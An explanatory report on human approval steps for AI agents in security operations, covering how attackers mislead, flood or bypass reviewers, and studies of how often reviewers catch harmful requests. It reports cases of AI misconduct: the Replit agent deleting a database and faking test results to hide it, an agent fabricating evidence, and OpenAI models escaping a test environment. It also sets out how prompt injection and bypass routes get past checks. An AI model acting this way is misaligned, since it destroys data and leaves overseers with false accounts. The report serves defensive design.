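# Human approval in AI-driven security systems: how attackers exploit it and how to design it to hold

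## The approval step and the ways it can be attacked

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of attack and responds to what it finds. Its work consists of triage (deciding which alerts matter), investigation (finding out what happened and which machine and user were involved) and response (for example, disconnecting a laptop from the network or disabling an account). SOCs increasingly give parts of this work to AI systems, but most still have a person approve actions with serious consequences.

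Human approval protects against the AI system's mistakes and against attackers who deceive it, but attackers also target the approval step itself. Security tools can wipe servers and lock people out of their accounts, so an attacker who gets a person to approve the wrong action, or gets an action to run without approval, can use those tools against their owner.

Alert volume drives SOCs towards automation. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. Most alerts are false alarms, though estimates vary. The same paper gives "as much as 80%" in one place and "up to 99%" in another.

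Older tools help only partly. A SIEM (security information and event management system) collects logs from across the organisation and raises an alert when they match a rule. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software monitors individual machines and can isolate them. A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform connects such tools and runs fixed playbooks. Mohsin and colleagues note that these playbooks often fail to adapt to new kinds of attack. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) adds that human analysts weigh context that rules capture badly, such as what the business needs from a given machine. Language models look attractive because they can take in some of that context.

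An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. Given an alert, it picks a log to search, reads the result, picks the next search, and eventually reaches a conclusion and often proposes an action. At the *approval step*, a proposed action waits until a person, the *reviewer*, allows or refuses it. A *request* is one proposed action put before a reviewer. A *harmful request* is one the reviewer should refuse, whether an attacker or the agent's own error produced it.

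### The path of one request

A real case shows the first half of the path. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou) describes how researchers worked as entry-level analysts in a university's SOC, built an agent for it and ran the agent on real alerts. In one alert, traffic between a machine inside the network and an outside address matched the signature of a known backdoor.

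The agent searched the SIEM's logs for the traffic. It looked up the outside domain on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many malware scanners. It then searched a second log system for the machine's internal address, used the address-assignment logs to identify the device that had held it, and looked up the device's owner in the user directory. It reported that the machine was probably compromised and recommended isolating it and blocking the outside domain and address.

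An analyst reads such a report and accepts it or sends the agent back with more instructions. The system logs every tool call, so the analyst can retrace the investigation. First-tier analysts in that SOC are students. When they cannot settle an alert, they pass it to a second-tier analyst, who has more access and decides on the response. This is an example of *escalation*, which means passing a decision from the AI system to a person, or from one person to a more senior one.

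The agent's report describes the outside domain as a "confirmed" control server for the backdoor, based on 17 of 95 scanners flagging the domain and none flagging the address itself. The conclusion may well be right, but a reviewer who reads only the conclusion sees a level of certainty that the evidence does not quite justify, even though no attacker did anything to cause this.

Checking an agent's work also takes time. Banstola and colleagues report a saving of about 40% per ticket, but they tested only eight tickets and acted as the analysts themselves. They worked each ticket twice, once with the agent and once by hand. On the four tickets they did by hand first, the pass with the agent took less than half as long. On the four where the agent went first, the totals were about 40 minutes with the agent and 42 without. Whichever pass came second benefited from familiarity with the ticket,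 so the true saving probably lies between these two results. A reviewer in daily work, however, sees each request for the first time, without that benefit.

This university agent stops at a recommendation. Where software also carries out the action, the path is longer:

1. A detector, such as the SIEM or the EDR software, raises an alert.
2. The agent reads the alert, gathers evidence and proposes an action.
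3. The proposal becomes a request and joins a queue.
4. A reviewer opens the request, reads what the screen shows and allows or refuses it.
5. The workflow software writes an approval record: who decided, on what, and when.
6. The executor, meaning the software that holds the credentials for isolating machines or disabling accounts, checks for an approval and runs the action.

The approval record and the executor are easy to forget because the reviewer rarely sees either. When a reviewer approves isolating a laptop, the executor carries out the instruction it receives, which may differ from what the reviewer saw.

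### Approval before an action and supervision after it

An agent that needs approval waits for a reviewer to decide before it acts. Under supervision, the agent acts at once, and a person reviews the result later and can undo it. Supervision is faster, which matters because attacks often outpace human response, as Mohsin and colleagues point out. But it only works if the action can be undone. An analyst can reconnect a laptop in minutes, while restoring a wiped server is slow and requires a good backup. Mohsin and colleagues therefore propose five levels of autonomy, from fully manual to fully autonomous, and match the level to the task instead of setting one level for the whole SOC.

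The most detailed figures on current practice come from Darktrace, a vendor that sells AI security products and so has an interest in the results. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 1,500 IT security leaders in 14 countries. In *Chapter 3*, which covers security operations, 70% of respondents said that AI in their SOC can act with human approval, and 14% said that it can act independently, at least for some actions. Another 13% said that AI only recommends, 2% that it plays no role, and 1% were not sure.

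These are respondents' beliefs about their own SOCs, and they vary with rank. Darktrace found that 18% of executives thought their AI had high autonomy, against 14% of the whole sample. The question also allowed only one answer per SOC, although a SOC can require approval for one kind of action and merely supervise another. Darktrace's blog post *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 86% do not let AI take even small remediation actions without human oversight. That figure appears to cover everyone outside the 14%, which would include people whose AI takes no actions and people who did not know.

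In Darktrace's survey, 89% also said that they had good visibility into the reasoning behind AI outputs, yet 74% said that they were limiting AI's autonomy until explainability improved. If both percentages describe the same respondents, at least 63% said both. Many security professionals seem to think they can follow the AI's reasoning but still do not trust it to act alone, so they rely heavily on the human reviewer.

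A second vendor, Cyware, polled just over 100 people at the RSA security conference in 2026, and 77% wanted AI security tools to operate under human oversight (Knowles, 2026, *Security teams want AI tools under human oversight*). The sample is small, and people's preferences may differ from what their employers do.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company's agent proposes 400 actions a day. Of these, 300 only read data, for example by searching logs or looking up directory entries. Another 80 are easy to reverse, typically isolating a laptop. The remaining 20 are hard to reverse, such as wiping a server. Two reviewers are on duty, and each can carefully review 25 requests a day.

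Together the reviewers can properly examine 50 requests. If the company sent every action through the approval step, they would face eight times that many. Exempting the 300 reads would still leave 100 requests, twice their capacity. If only the 20 hard-to-reverse actions needed approval, the reviewers would have room for 30 more, but the 80 laptop isolations would run without anyone's approval. Sorting actions by risk therefore matters as much as the reviewers' diligence.

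The figure of 25 is invented, like the rest, but plausible. A reviewer with no other duties would have about 19 minutes per request in an eight-hour shift, though reviewers usually have other work. With the agent's help, the researchers in the university SOC took about 10 minutes on a ticket that was new to them.

### Who attacks the approval step

An outsider who controls text that the agent reads can attack without contacting anyone at the company. *Prompt injection* is text planted in material an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, traces the weakness to the lack of separation between data and instructions in AI agents. A language model receives both as text, and nothing in the text reliably marks which is which.

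Agents in a SOC are unusually exposed to this because their job is to read what attackers leave behind. Suspicious emails, file names and web pages all contain words that an outsider chose, and log entries often record whatever a remote machine sent. The outsider can also plant false evidence instead of instructions. An agent that faithfully follows its orders may then propose wiping an innocent server.

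It is less clear how often these attacks happen in practice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications for the third year running, despite a relatively low number of recorded incidents. The low count is only partly reassuring, because an organisation that cannot reconstruct what its agent read will not record a prompt injection as such. OWASP lists poor logging of agents' actions as a separate threat. In the release that OWASP (2026) published with the new edition, Steve Wilson, who founded the ranking, advises organisations to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and to put enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do.

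A different outsider ignores the agent and contacts the reviewer by phone or message, posing as a colleague or supplier. The agent may be working perfectly, and its request may even describe the action accurately, but the outsider gives the reviewer a false reason for approving it immediately.

An insider already has legitimate access. A reviewer may be dishonest, but the people who maintain the workflow may have more power than the people who use it, since they can change who counts as a reviewer, which actions need approval, or what the agent's standing instructions say. In the university system that Banstola and colleagues built, analysts can edit those instructions from the chat window. This helps them adapt an investigation to local policy, and it is fairly harmless when the agent can only recommend actions. If the agent could also carry out actions, the same feature would let one employee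 change what it proposes to everyone else.

An agent can also exceed its instructions with no attacker involved. OWASP describes an incident at Replit in which the company's AI coding agent deleted a real database and produced false test results that concealed the loss. Anyone who relied on the agent's own account would have seen nothing wrong. Albanese and colleagues note that language models can also give different outputs for identical inputs and sometimes fabricate information. They expect analysts to demand evidence for every suggestion, as they would from a human colleague. This is sensible, but the paper does not measure how often analysts do it.

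### Three kinds of failure

These adversaries start from different places, but their attacks on the approval step all mislead the reviewer, flood the queue or bypass the step.

A misled reviewer makes a real decision based on false information, which usually originates earlier on the path, in the evidence that the agent read or the summary that it wrote. At the invented company, the agent might report that a healthy server is beyond saving, and the reviewer, who sees a tidy explanation and a plausible recommendation, allows the wipe. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, makes this easier. The *catch rate*, the share of harmful requests that reviewers refuse, measures how well they resist being misled.

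*Flooding* means deliberately raising the number of alerts or requests so that reviewers stop examining them. It targets the queue but can start at the detector, since an outsider who can set off alerts can indirectly set off requests. No single request has to be deceptive. Reviewers who have approved dozens of harmless requests in a row lose attention, an effect known as *approval fatigue*, and approve the harmful one too. Even if reviewers stay careful, the attacker may still benefit, because a request to isolate a compromised machine has to wait behind the others. An agent that repeatedly retries a refused action can cause the same overload without an attacker.

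In a bypass, an action runs without a valid approval. This can happen at the approval record, at the executor, or through a route that avoids the queue. The executor may never check the record, or the record may not specify exactly what was approved, so that an approval for isolating one laptop also works for wiping a server. An attacker with stolen credentials may be able to give the executor orders directly. An agent may also have a second tool that achieves the same effect as the guarded one but needs no approval.

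The three attacks would fare differently against a reviewer with perfect concentration and unlimited time. Flooding would not work. Misleading the reviewer would be harder, but would still succeed wherever all the evidence the reviewer could reach was false. A bypass would be unaffected because it does not depend on the reviewer's judgement. Training and staffing therefore do not prevent a bypass, and even a flawless executor does not protect a reviewer who has been deceived.

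One failure can also lead to another. A flooded reviewer is easier to mislead because checking evidence is the first step people skip when they are short of time. When the queue is always too long, managers also have a reason to exempt more actions from approval, which creates a permanent way around the step without an attacker having to find one.

### The names OWASP uses

OWASP has published two lists that cover these threats. Its threat guide for agents has entries T1 to T17, and the shorter *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) has entries ASI01 to ASI10. Neither list is organized by the path a request takes, so one failure can appear under several names.

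| Failure | Place on the path | Closest entries, T1–T17 | Closest entries, ASI01–ASI10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer misled | The reviewer's decision, often after a fault at the agent | T15 Human Manipulation; T6 Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation | ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation; ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack |
| Queue flooded | The queue | T10 Overwhelming Human in the Loop | No entry named for it |
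| Step bypassed | The approval record, the executor, or a route around the queue | T16 Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse; T9 Identity Spoofing & Impersonation; T3 Privilege Compromise | ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse; ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication |

The OWASP entries match the three failures only loosely in places. T10 is mainly about excessive requests and decision fatigue, but its scenarios also include misleading the reviewer by tampering with the interface to hide critical information. T16 includes "consent bypass", where missing checks let an agent approve a sensitive action that no user intended. An agent that exceeds its instructions can cause any of the three failures, and OWASP covers such agents separately under T7 Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors and ASI10 Rogue Agents. Classifications also differ within OWASP. The threat guide uses the Replit deletion as an example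 of a supply-chain attack, while the post by Sotiropoulos and colleagues uses it as an example of a rogue agent.

In August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of a third list, the Top 10 for applications built on language models. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection ranks first, disclosure of sensitive information second and "excessive agency" third. Excessive agency means, roughly, that a system has more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. It determines how much damage a failure of the approval step can do, though it is not itself an attack on that step.

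OWASP's guide also recommends defences, some of which conflict. It prescribes human confirmation for high-risk actions as a remedy for misaligned agents, but each added confirmation lengthens the queue that T10 describes as a target. To relieve reviewers, it advises automating low-risk approvals, limiting notifications and supplying short AI-written explanations to speed up decisions. Yet under ASI09, Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe cases in which confident, polished explanations misled people into approving harmful actions. Such explanations help only to the extent that something other than the agent can verify them.

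OWASP's table of seventeen threats has no separate entry for two of the four adversaries. T15 covers manipulation that reaches people through the agent, which excludes a caller who talks a reviewer into approving a request. T9 covers anyone who acts under a false identity, so it doesn't apply to a dishonest administrator who uses their own account. A team that copies its threat model from the table will have to add both.

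## How often reviewers catch a harmful request

Nobody can directly observe what share of harmful requests reviewers catch in daily work, because a harmful request that a reviewer approves looks like any other approval until it causes damage. Researchers instead plant harmful requests and count how many people refuse them. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Code, its agent for writing software. In manual mode, Claude Code shows the user a permission prompt before it runs a command, so the user acts as the reviewer.

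### Anthropic's comparison

The results appear in Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026). Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated classifier that blocks actions it flags as dangerous, and Anthropic wanted to know whether this was at least as safe as asking the user.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

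The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after at least 50 prompts, while auto mode's stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. It follows that both caught 137 and both missed 110, so adding a human reviewer to auto mode would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people were less likely to catch a harmful command when the software had missed it.

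Anthropic sells the product and had a commercial reason to want this result, since people get more out of an agent that can run for hours without stopping. In its announcement, Anthropic calls the planted commands "clearly dangerous" but doesn't list them or explain who chose them. Auto mode targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the planted commands were typical examples of these, the 89% overstates how well the classifier catches harmful commands.

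The announcement also gives no false-alarm rate for the people or the software in this experiment. A tester or classifier that rejected every command would score 100%.

Unless the vendor placed the dangerous command at random, part of the fall from 17% to 5% may reflect which testers reached the later prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people when fresh and when tired. Testers who click through prompts quickly will probably reach the fiftieth sooner.

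The artificial setting could have raised or lowered the catch rate. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. But people tend to pay more attention when they know they are being evaluated, and an obviously dangerous command should be easier to spot than one an attacker has disguised. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but even if real developers caught four times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would still approve almost half.

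Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the kind of work they were doing, and flagged sessions are not a random sample.

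Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Wiping a company's server is such a change, so the advice applies to the requests for which a low catch rate would do the most damage.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate can't show it, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

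The approval rate mixes three quantities. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses by mistake or for some other reason. Then

approval rate = 1 − *hc* − (1 − *h*)*f*

One observed number cannot fix three unknowns. Each of the three invented reviewers below decides on 10,000 requests and refuses 300 of them.

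| Reviewer | Harmful requests received | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 300 | 300 | 0 | 97% | 100% |
| Mostly inattentive | 300 | 41 | 259 | 97% | 14% |
| Refuses only the wrong ones | 10 | 0 | 300 | 97% | 0% |

The problem gets worse as harmful requests become rarer. Suppose the company in the worked example sends its two reviewers 50 requests a day, the most they can examine properly, and 1% are harmful. In 20 days they see 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. Perfect reviewers approve 990, or 99.0%. Reviewers who catch only 13.6% of the harmful requests, and never refuse a harmless one, approve 998 or 999, or about 99.9%. A manager who watches the approval rate will see a difference of less than one percentage point, even though the second pair of reviewers let eight or nine harmful actions run.

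Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for a whole task, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that people using the same product do sometimes disagree with it. But the gap may be due as much to the kind of question as to how much attention users pay. A user can reject a plan simply because they would rather do the job another way, but they are unlikely to have a preference about a command that lists the files in a folder.

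How people configure the product is better evidence of *approval fatigue*. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Some of these users will have had good reasons, such as working on a disposable machine. Still, many evidently found the prompts tiresome enough to remove them, and their choices applied to harmful commands as well as harmless ones.

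### Security analysts working with AI

The closest equivalent in security to Anthropic's experiment is a Microsoft researcher's randomized trial of a Microsoft AI agent. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) gave 167 professional security analysts a queue of 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious, to judge as malicious or not. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdict, a short justification, and how often such verdicts were correct. A third received the emails in the order the agent had ranked them, without knowing that an agent was involved.

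The agent had judged every email in the original collection correctly, so Bono planted mistakes by reversing some verdicts and giving each a justification taken from a similar email. Each queue contained one malicious email marked as harmless and one harmless email marked as malicious.

Professional analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed the wrongly cleared email 46% of the time, even though they knew the agent made errors. Analysts without AI missed it 17% of the time. The order of the queue may explain part of the gap, because analysts with the agent always saw the wrongly cleared email after the ones it had flagged, while the others saw the emails in random order.

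Bono found no comparable effect when the agent wrongly called an email malicious. Analysts who saw the agent's verdict also called the email malicious 54% of the time, compared with 48% for analysts who judged the same emails unaided, and the difference was not statistically significant. He concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's verdict when it calls an email malicious. But each figure is based on only about 50 decisions, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

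For an approval step, the more important error is calling a harmless email malicious, because the agent then proposes an action against something innocent, which is a harmful request. Analysts correctly judged 46% of these emails harmless when they saw the agent's verdict and 52% when they didn't, so much of the difficulty evidently lay in the emails themselves. The payment scheme also made mistakes more likely. Analysts earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless one, so an unsure analyst often did better to answer "malicious".

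Microsoft's product closes emails it judges harmless without showing them to an analyst. Bono argues that the trial supports this, because analysts mostly agree with the agent on those emails and their time is better spent elsewhere. Closing the emails automatically does save time, but it misses every malicious email that the agent wrongly judges harmless. Analysts who saw the agent's wrong verdict still caught 54% of these emails.

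*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is a field study of how six analysts in a university SOC handled an agent's proposals on live alerts, across 108 tickets. The agent could only read data and draft a report, and the analysts decided what went into the final version.

The analysts reused at least part of the draft's text on 91% of the tickets but kept its verdict on only 67%. On 34 tickets, they deleted the recommended action and filed the report without one. All 34 were among the 70 tickets on which the agent had called the alert uncertain or malicious, so the analysts rejected the recommendation on about half of those tickets, far above the 3% refusal rate in Claude Code.

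Many of the deletions reflected local knowledge. The agent called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from a single detection rule that fires on a kind of network tunnel that students at that university routinely set up. The analysts knew this, and the agent had no way to look it up. In another case, the agent made up a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any tool's output. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address came from.

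Banstola and colleagues suggest that this record eases the worry about analysts trusting AI too much, which goes a little further than their data. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so nobody knows how many mistakes the analysts missed or how many of the deleted actions they should have kept. On 91 of the 108 tickets, the analysts sent the agent no further question or instruction after starting it, although they may have checked the evidence on the screen. They also used the agent voluntarily and chose which alerts to give it. It was an experimental tool that the managers had not officially adopted, and people are probably more suspicious of such a tool than of one their employer tells them to use.

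The analysts also corrected the agent only by deleting actions, never by adding one. Bono's analysts likewise became less alert when the agent reported no threat. An approval step cannot help much when the agent fails to propose a needed action, because there is no request to review.

Other research on security work is less direct. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) describes a benchmark in which 148 participants investigated two alerts, some by hand and some with an AI product from Dropzone AI. Those using the product reached the right conclusion 97% and 85% of the time on the two alerts, compared with 68% and 63% for those working by hand. From the first alert to the second, the thoroughness of investigations fell by 16% with the product and 29% without it. Dropzone AI says it commissioned the study.

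These results suggest that a good tool can reduce tiredness as well as cause it, by taking over the tedious parts of an investigation. But two alerts are much less work than a full shift, and the second may have been harder. The published summary also gives no separate result for cases in which the AI was wrong, the only ones that would show whether people refuse bad advice.

Practitioners worry about over-reliance on language models. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in SOCs at 17 organisations. Participants had traditionally worried about false alarms, but as they handed more work to language models, they worried more about real attacks that everyone would miss. Over-reliance was on the interviewers' list of five risks to discuss, so it was likely to come up. But most participants also rejected language models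 for core decisions such as incident analysis, and they are unlikely to have done that to please an interviewer.

### How far the coding result carries over

Only the experiments with planted errors yield anything like a catch rate.

| Study | What reviewers had to catch | Caught with AI involved | Caught without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, paid testers | A dangerous command in a permission prompt | 13.6% | Not measured |
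| Bono, security analysts | A harmless email that the agent called malicious | 46% | 52% |
| Bono, security analysts | A malicious email that the agent cleared | 54% | 83% |

The analysts and programmers in this table worked under different conditions, so their results don't prove that analysts are three or four times as careful. Bono's analysts only had to judge emails, and they spent nearly a minute on each on average. Random guessing would have been right about half the time. A developer using Claude Code is trying to finish a piece of software, and the approval prompt interrupts that work. The testers also had no reason to expect a trap in any particular prompt, while the analysts knew that some of the emails were malicious.

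A SOC reviewer falls somewhere between the two. Reviewing is part of the job, and the analyst's name goes on the decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability, along with the task and the interface, among the factors that seem to affect how strongly people defer to machines. But a harmful request in a SOC may come from an attacker who has worked to make it plausible, and neither experiment tested reviewers against such an attacker.

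A SOC therefore should not use the 13.6% figure in its risk calculations as if it had been measured in a SOC. The decline over a session is more likely to apply to a SOC, because it depends more on repetition than on programming. In the worked example, sending the reviewers all 100 actions that change something would give each of them 50 requests a day, which is about where the testers' catch rate had dropped to 5%. The reviewers would have more time per request than a tester who clicks through prompts every minute or so, but twice as many requests as they can examine properly.

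None of these studies measures how often experienced analysts working a live queue refuse a harmful containment action, such as wiping a healthy server, so a SOC would have to measure its own catch rate.

### Why attention fails

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). A reviewer who approves wiping an innocent server makes an error of commission. Bono's analysts made an error of omission when they passed over a malicious email that the agent had cleared.

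The research literature mostly attributes complacency and automation bias to limited attention rather than laziness. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military and explained both by how people allocate attention. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to a source that is nearly always right, which is sensible most of the time but fails when the source is wrong.

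Language models make this worse in one respect, because they explain themselves fluently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that such explanations make an answer more credible, whether or not it deserves to be. Definite answers can also mislead. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people without security training classified phishing emails and network intrusions with a language model's help. They did better overall, but when the model was wrong, definite answers amplified their errors. So how the screen presents the agent's reasoning matters a good deal, even when the reasoning stays the same.

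*Anchoring* is a related effect, in which people's judgement shifts towards a number or verdict they saw first. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) shows it in an experiment with pathology experts. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, their estimate moved from one side of a 25% threshold to the other. These changes corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

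The researchers report this as an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560 assessments). That total includes assessments in which the AI was right, so the chance that an expert follows wrong advice could be considerably higher. Time pressure did not change how often the experts switched to a wrong answer, but it seems to have made their errors larger.

These pathologists formed an opinion before they saw the AI's, but a reviewer at an approval step usually sees the agent's verdict before forming one. The verdict appears at the top of the request, with a button to accept it.

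Harmful requests are also harder to catch when they are rare. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues from a SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, or between two and 13 a day, corresponded to true attacks. Another 49% were correct detections of activity that had a legitimate business reason. An analyst in that SOC correctly learns from thousands of examples that alerts are almost always harmless.

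Those are alerts rather than requests, and an agent should filter out most of the harmless ones before it proposes anything. But harmful requests are likely to be rare too. If 1% of requests are harmful and a reviewer sees 25 a day, a harmful one will appear about every four working days, and it won't be marked as harmful.

The rarity of harmful requests also means that most of a careful reviewer's refusals can be wrong. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 requests are harmful, and a reviewer catches 90% of them while wrongly refusing only 5% of the harmless ones. The reviewer refuses nine harmful requests and about 50 harmless ones, so only around 15% of the refusals are correct. Colleagues waiting for a laptop or a firewall change will mostly see the refusals as mistakes and may complain, while a reviewer who approves everything gets no complaints until an attack succeeds.

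### Whether oversight erodes skill

The problems so far concern attention, which rest or a smaller queue might restore. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that develops more slowly. The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises the work and knows about the current situation. When the system meets a case it cannot handle, it hands control to an operator who is badly prepared to take over.

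The same argument applies to a SOC. Analysts who investigate 20 alerts a day by hand learn which servers behave oddly on Mondays and what an ordinary login looks like. If they read 20 finished reports a day instead, they get much less of this practice, even though judging whether a report is wrong takes the same knowledge as writing it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarize it as "Oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that users must pursue their own goals while supervising an agent that produces plans, tool calls and text faster than anyone can read them. Users respond by taking shortcuts, lose track of the situation and then lose the skills they would need to understand it again. Training may reinforce this decline. If developers treat each approval as a sign of good work, agents could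 learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve.

Some steps of this argument are much better supported than others. The claim that people's attention and awareness suffer when they mainly watch a machine is fairly secure. It rests on experiments, including work by Endsley and Kiris in 1995 on operators who had to take over from automation. Anthropic's falling catch rate also supports it, subject to the reservation about who reached the later prompts.

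The evidence for lasting loss of skill is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study across several hospitals, which found signs of declining skill in doctors who perform colonoscopies after they began to use AI. That task has a strong visual component. They also cite brain recordings that showed reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which they call initial evidence. Writing an essay is quite different from making the judgements of a trained analyst.

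The paper's descriptions of supervising agents as tedious and as "babysitting" come from personal accounts in a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. These show that some people feel this way, but not how common the feeling is or whether those people catch fewer errors. The paper also cites a more informative study of experienced developers, who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

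Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop between tired reviewers and the training of agents a potential one. It is plausible because developers do train models on human feedback, but the paper gives no case in which approvals from tired reviewers made an agent harder to supervise.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to doubt the comparison, but it doesn't show that people cannot adapt. The analysts in the university SOC adapted to some extent by learning which of the agent's findings to discount.

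One of those analysts told Banstola and colleagues that the agent took over the boring procedural work and left more time to examine tickets in depth. If that is typical, an agent could build skill in one part of the job while eroding it in another. By the last two weeks of the study, the same analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

The researchers had given the agent only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered more experienced, because they would be more likely to notice wrong information. All of these analysts had worked there for at least six months and had learned to investigate by hand. New recruits who start with the agent on their first day would not have this experience, so the SOC would have to find another way to teach them what a wrong report looks like.

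## Deciding which actions need a person

If reviewers catch fewer harmful requests as the harmless ones pile up, a SOC has to choose which actions deserve their attention. It can do so in three steps:

1. Remove every permission that the agent does not need.
2. Forbid the actions that the agent should never take.
3. Sort the remaining actions by reversibility, reach and uncertainty. Some run automatically, some go to a reviewer as a random sample, and some always wait for a reviewer.

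Before an agent starts work, people should decide which of its actions need approval. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises designers or operators to make this decision instead of leaving it to the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, wrote the guidance with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

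### Removing permissions and forbidding actions

An agent can't misuse a permission it doesn't have, even if an attacker controls its instructions and the reviewer isn't paying attention. An agent that investigates alerts must search logs, but it seldom needs to open the password vault or create administrator accounts.

Removing permissions also makes it safer to let the remaining reads run without approval. Reading a file changes nothing on the machine, but an agent cannot unread a secret, as Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The company should therefore remove the agent's access to password files.

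Some actions are never part of the agent's job, such as switching off logging or changing the approval rules. Asking a reviewer to approve one wastes their time and gives an attacker a chance to get it approved. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends deny lists and constraints that agents cannot override, and would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. It advises holding requests to delete logs until a person approves them, but a SOC whose agent never needs to delete logs can forbid it.

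The executor, or the systems it controls, should enforce the ban, because an agent might not follow a written instruction. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files. In 56 of them, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of those, the instruction had dropped out of the model's working text, which the software condenses during long sessions.

Removing permissions reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI's models left their intended environment, partly by exploiting an unknown software flaw, and reached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately run the test without its usual safeguards. In response, the directorate recommended requiring approval for higher-risk activities, having a way to reverse agents' actions where necessary,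 and increasing autonomy only as confidence in the system grows.

### Reversibility, reach and uncertainty

*Reversibility* is how quickly and completely someone can restore the earlier state. It depends on an action's effect, which can be hard to guess from its name. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes for a user. The agent could not undo the removal, even though a change to a waiting list sounds reversible.

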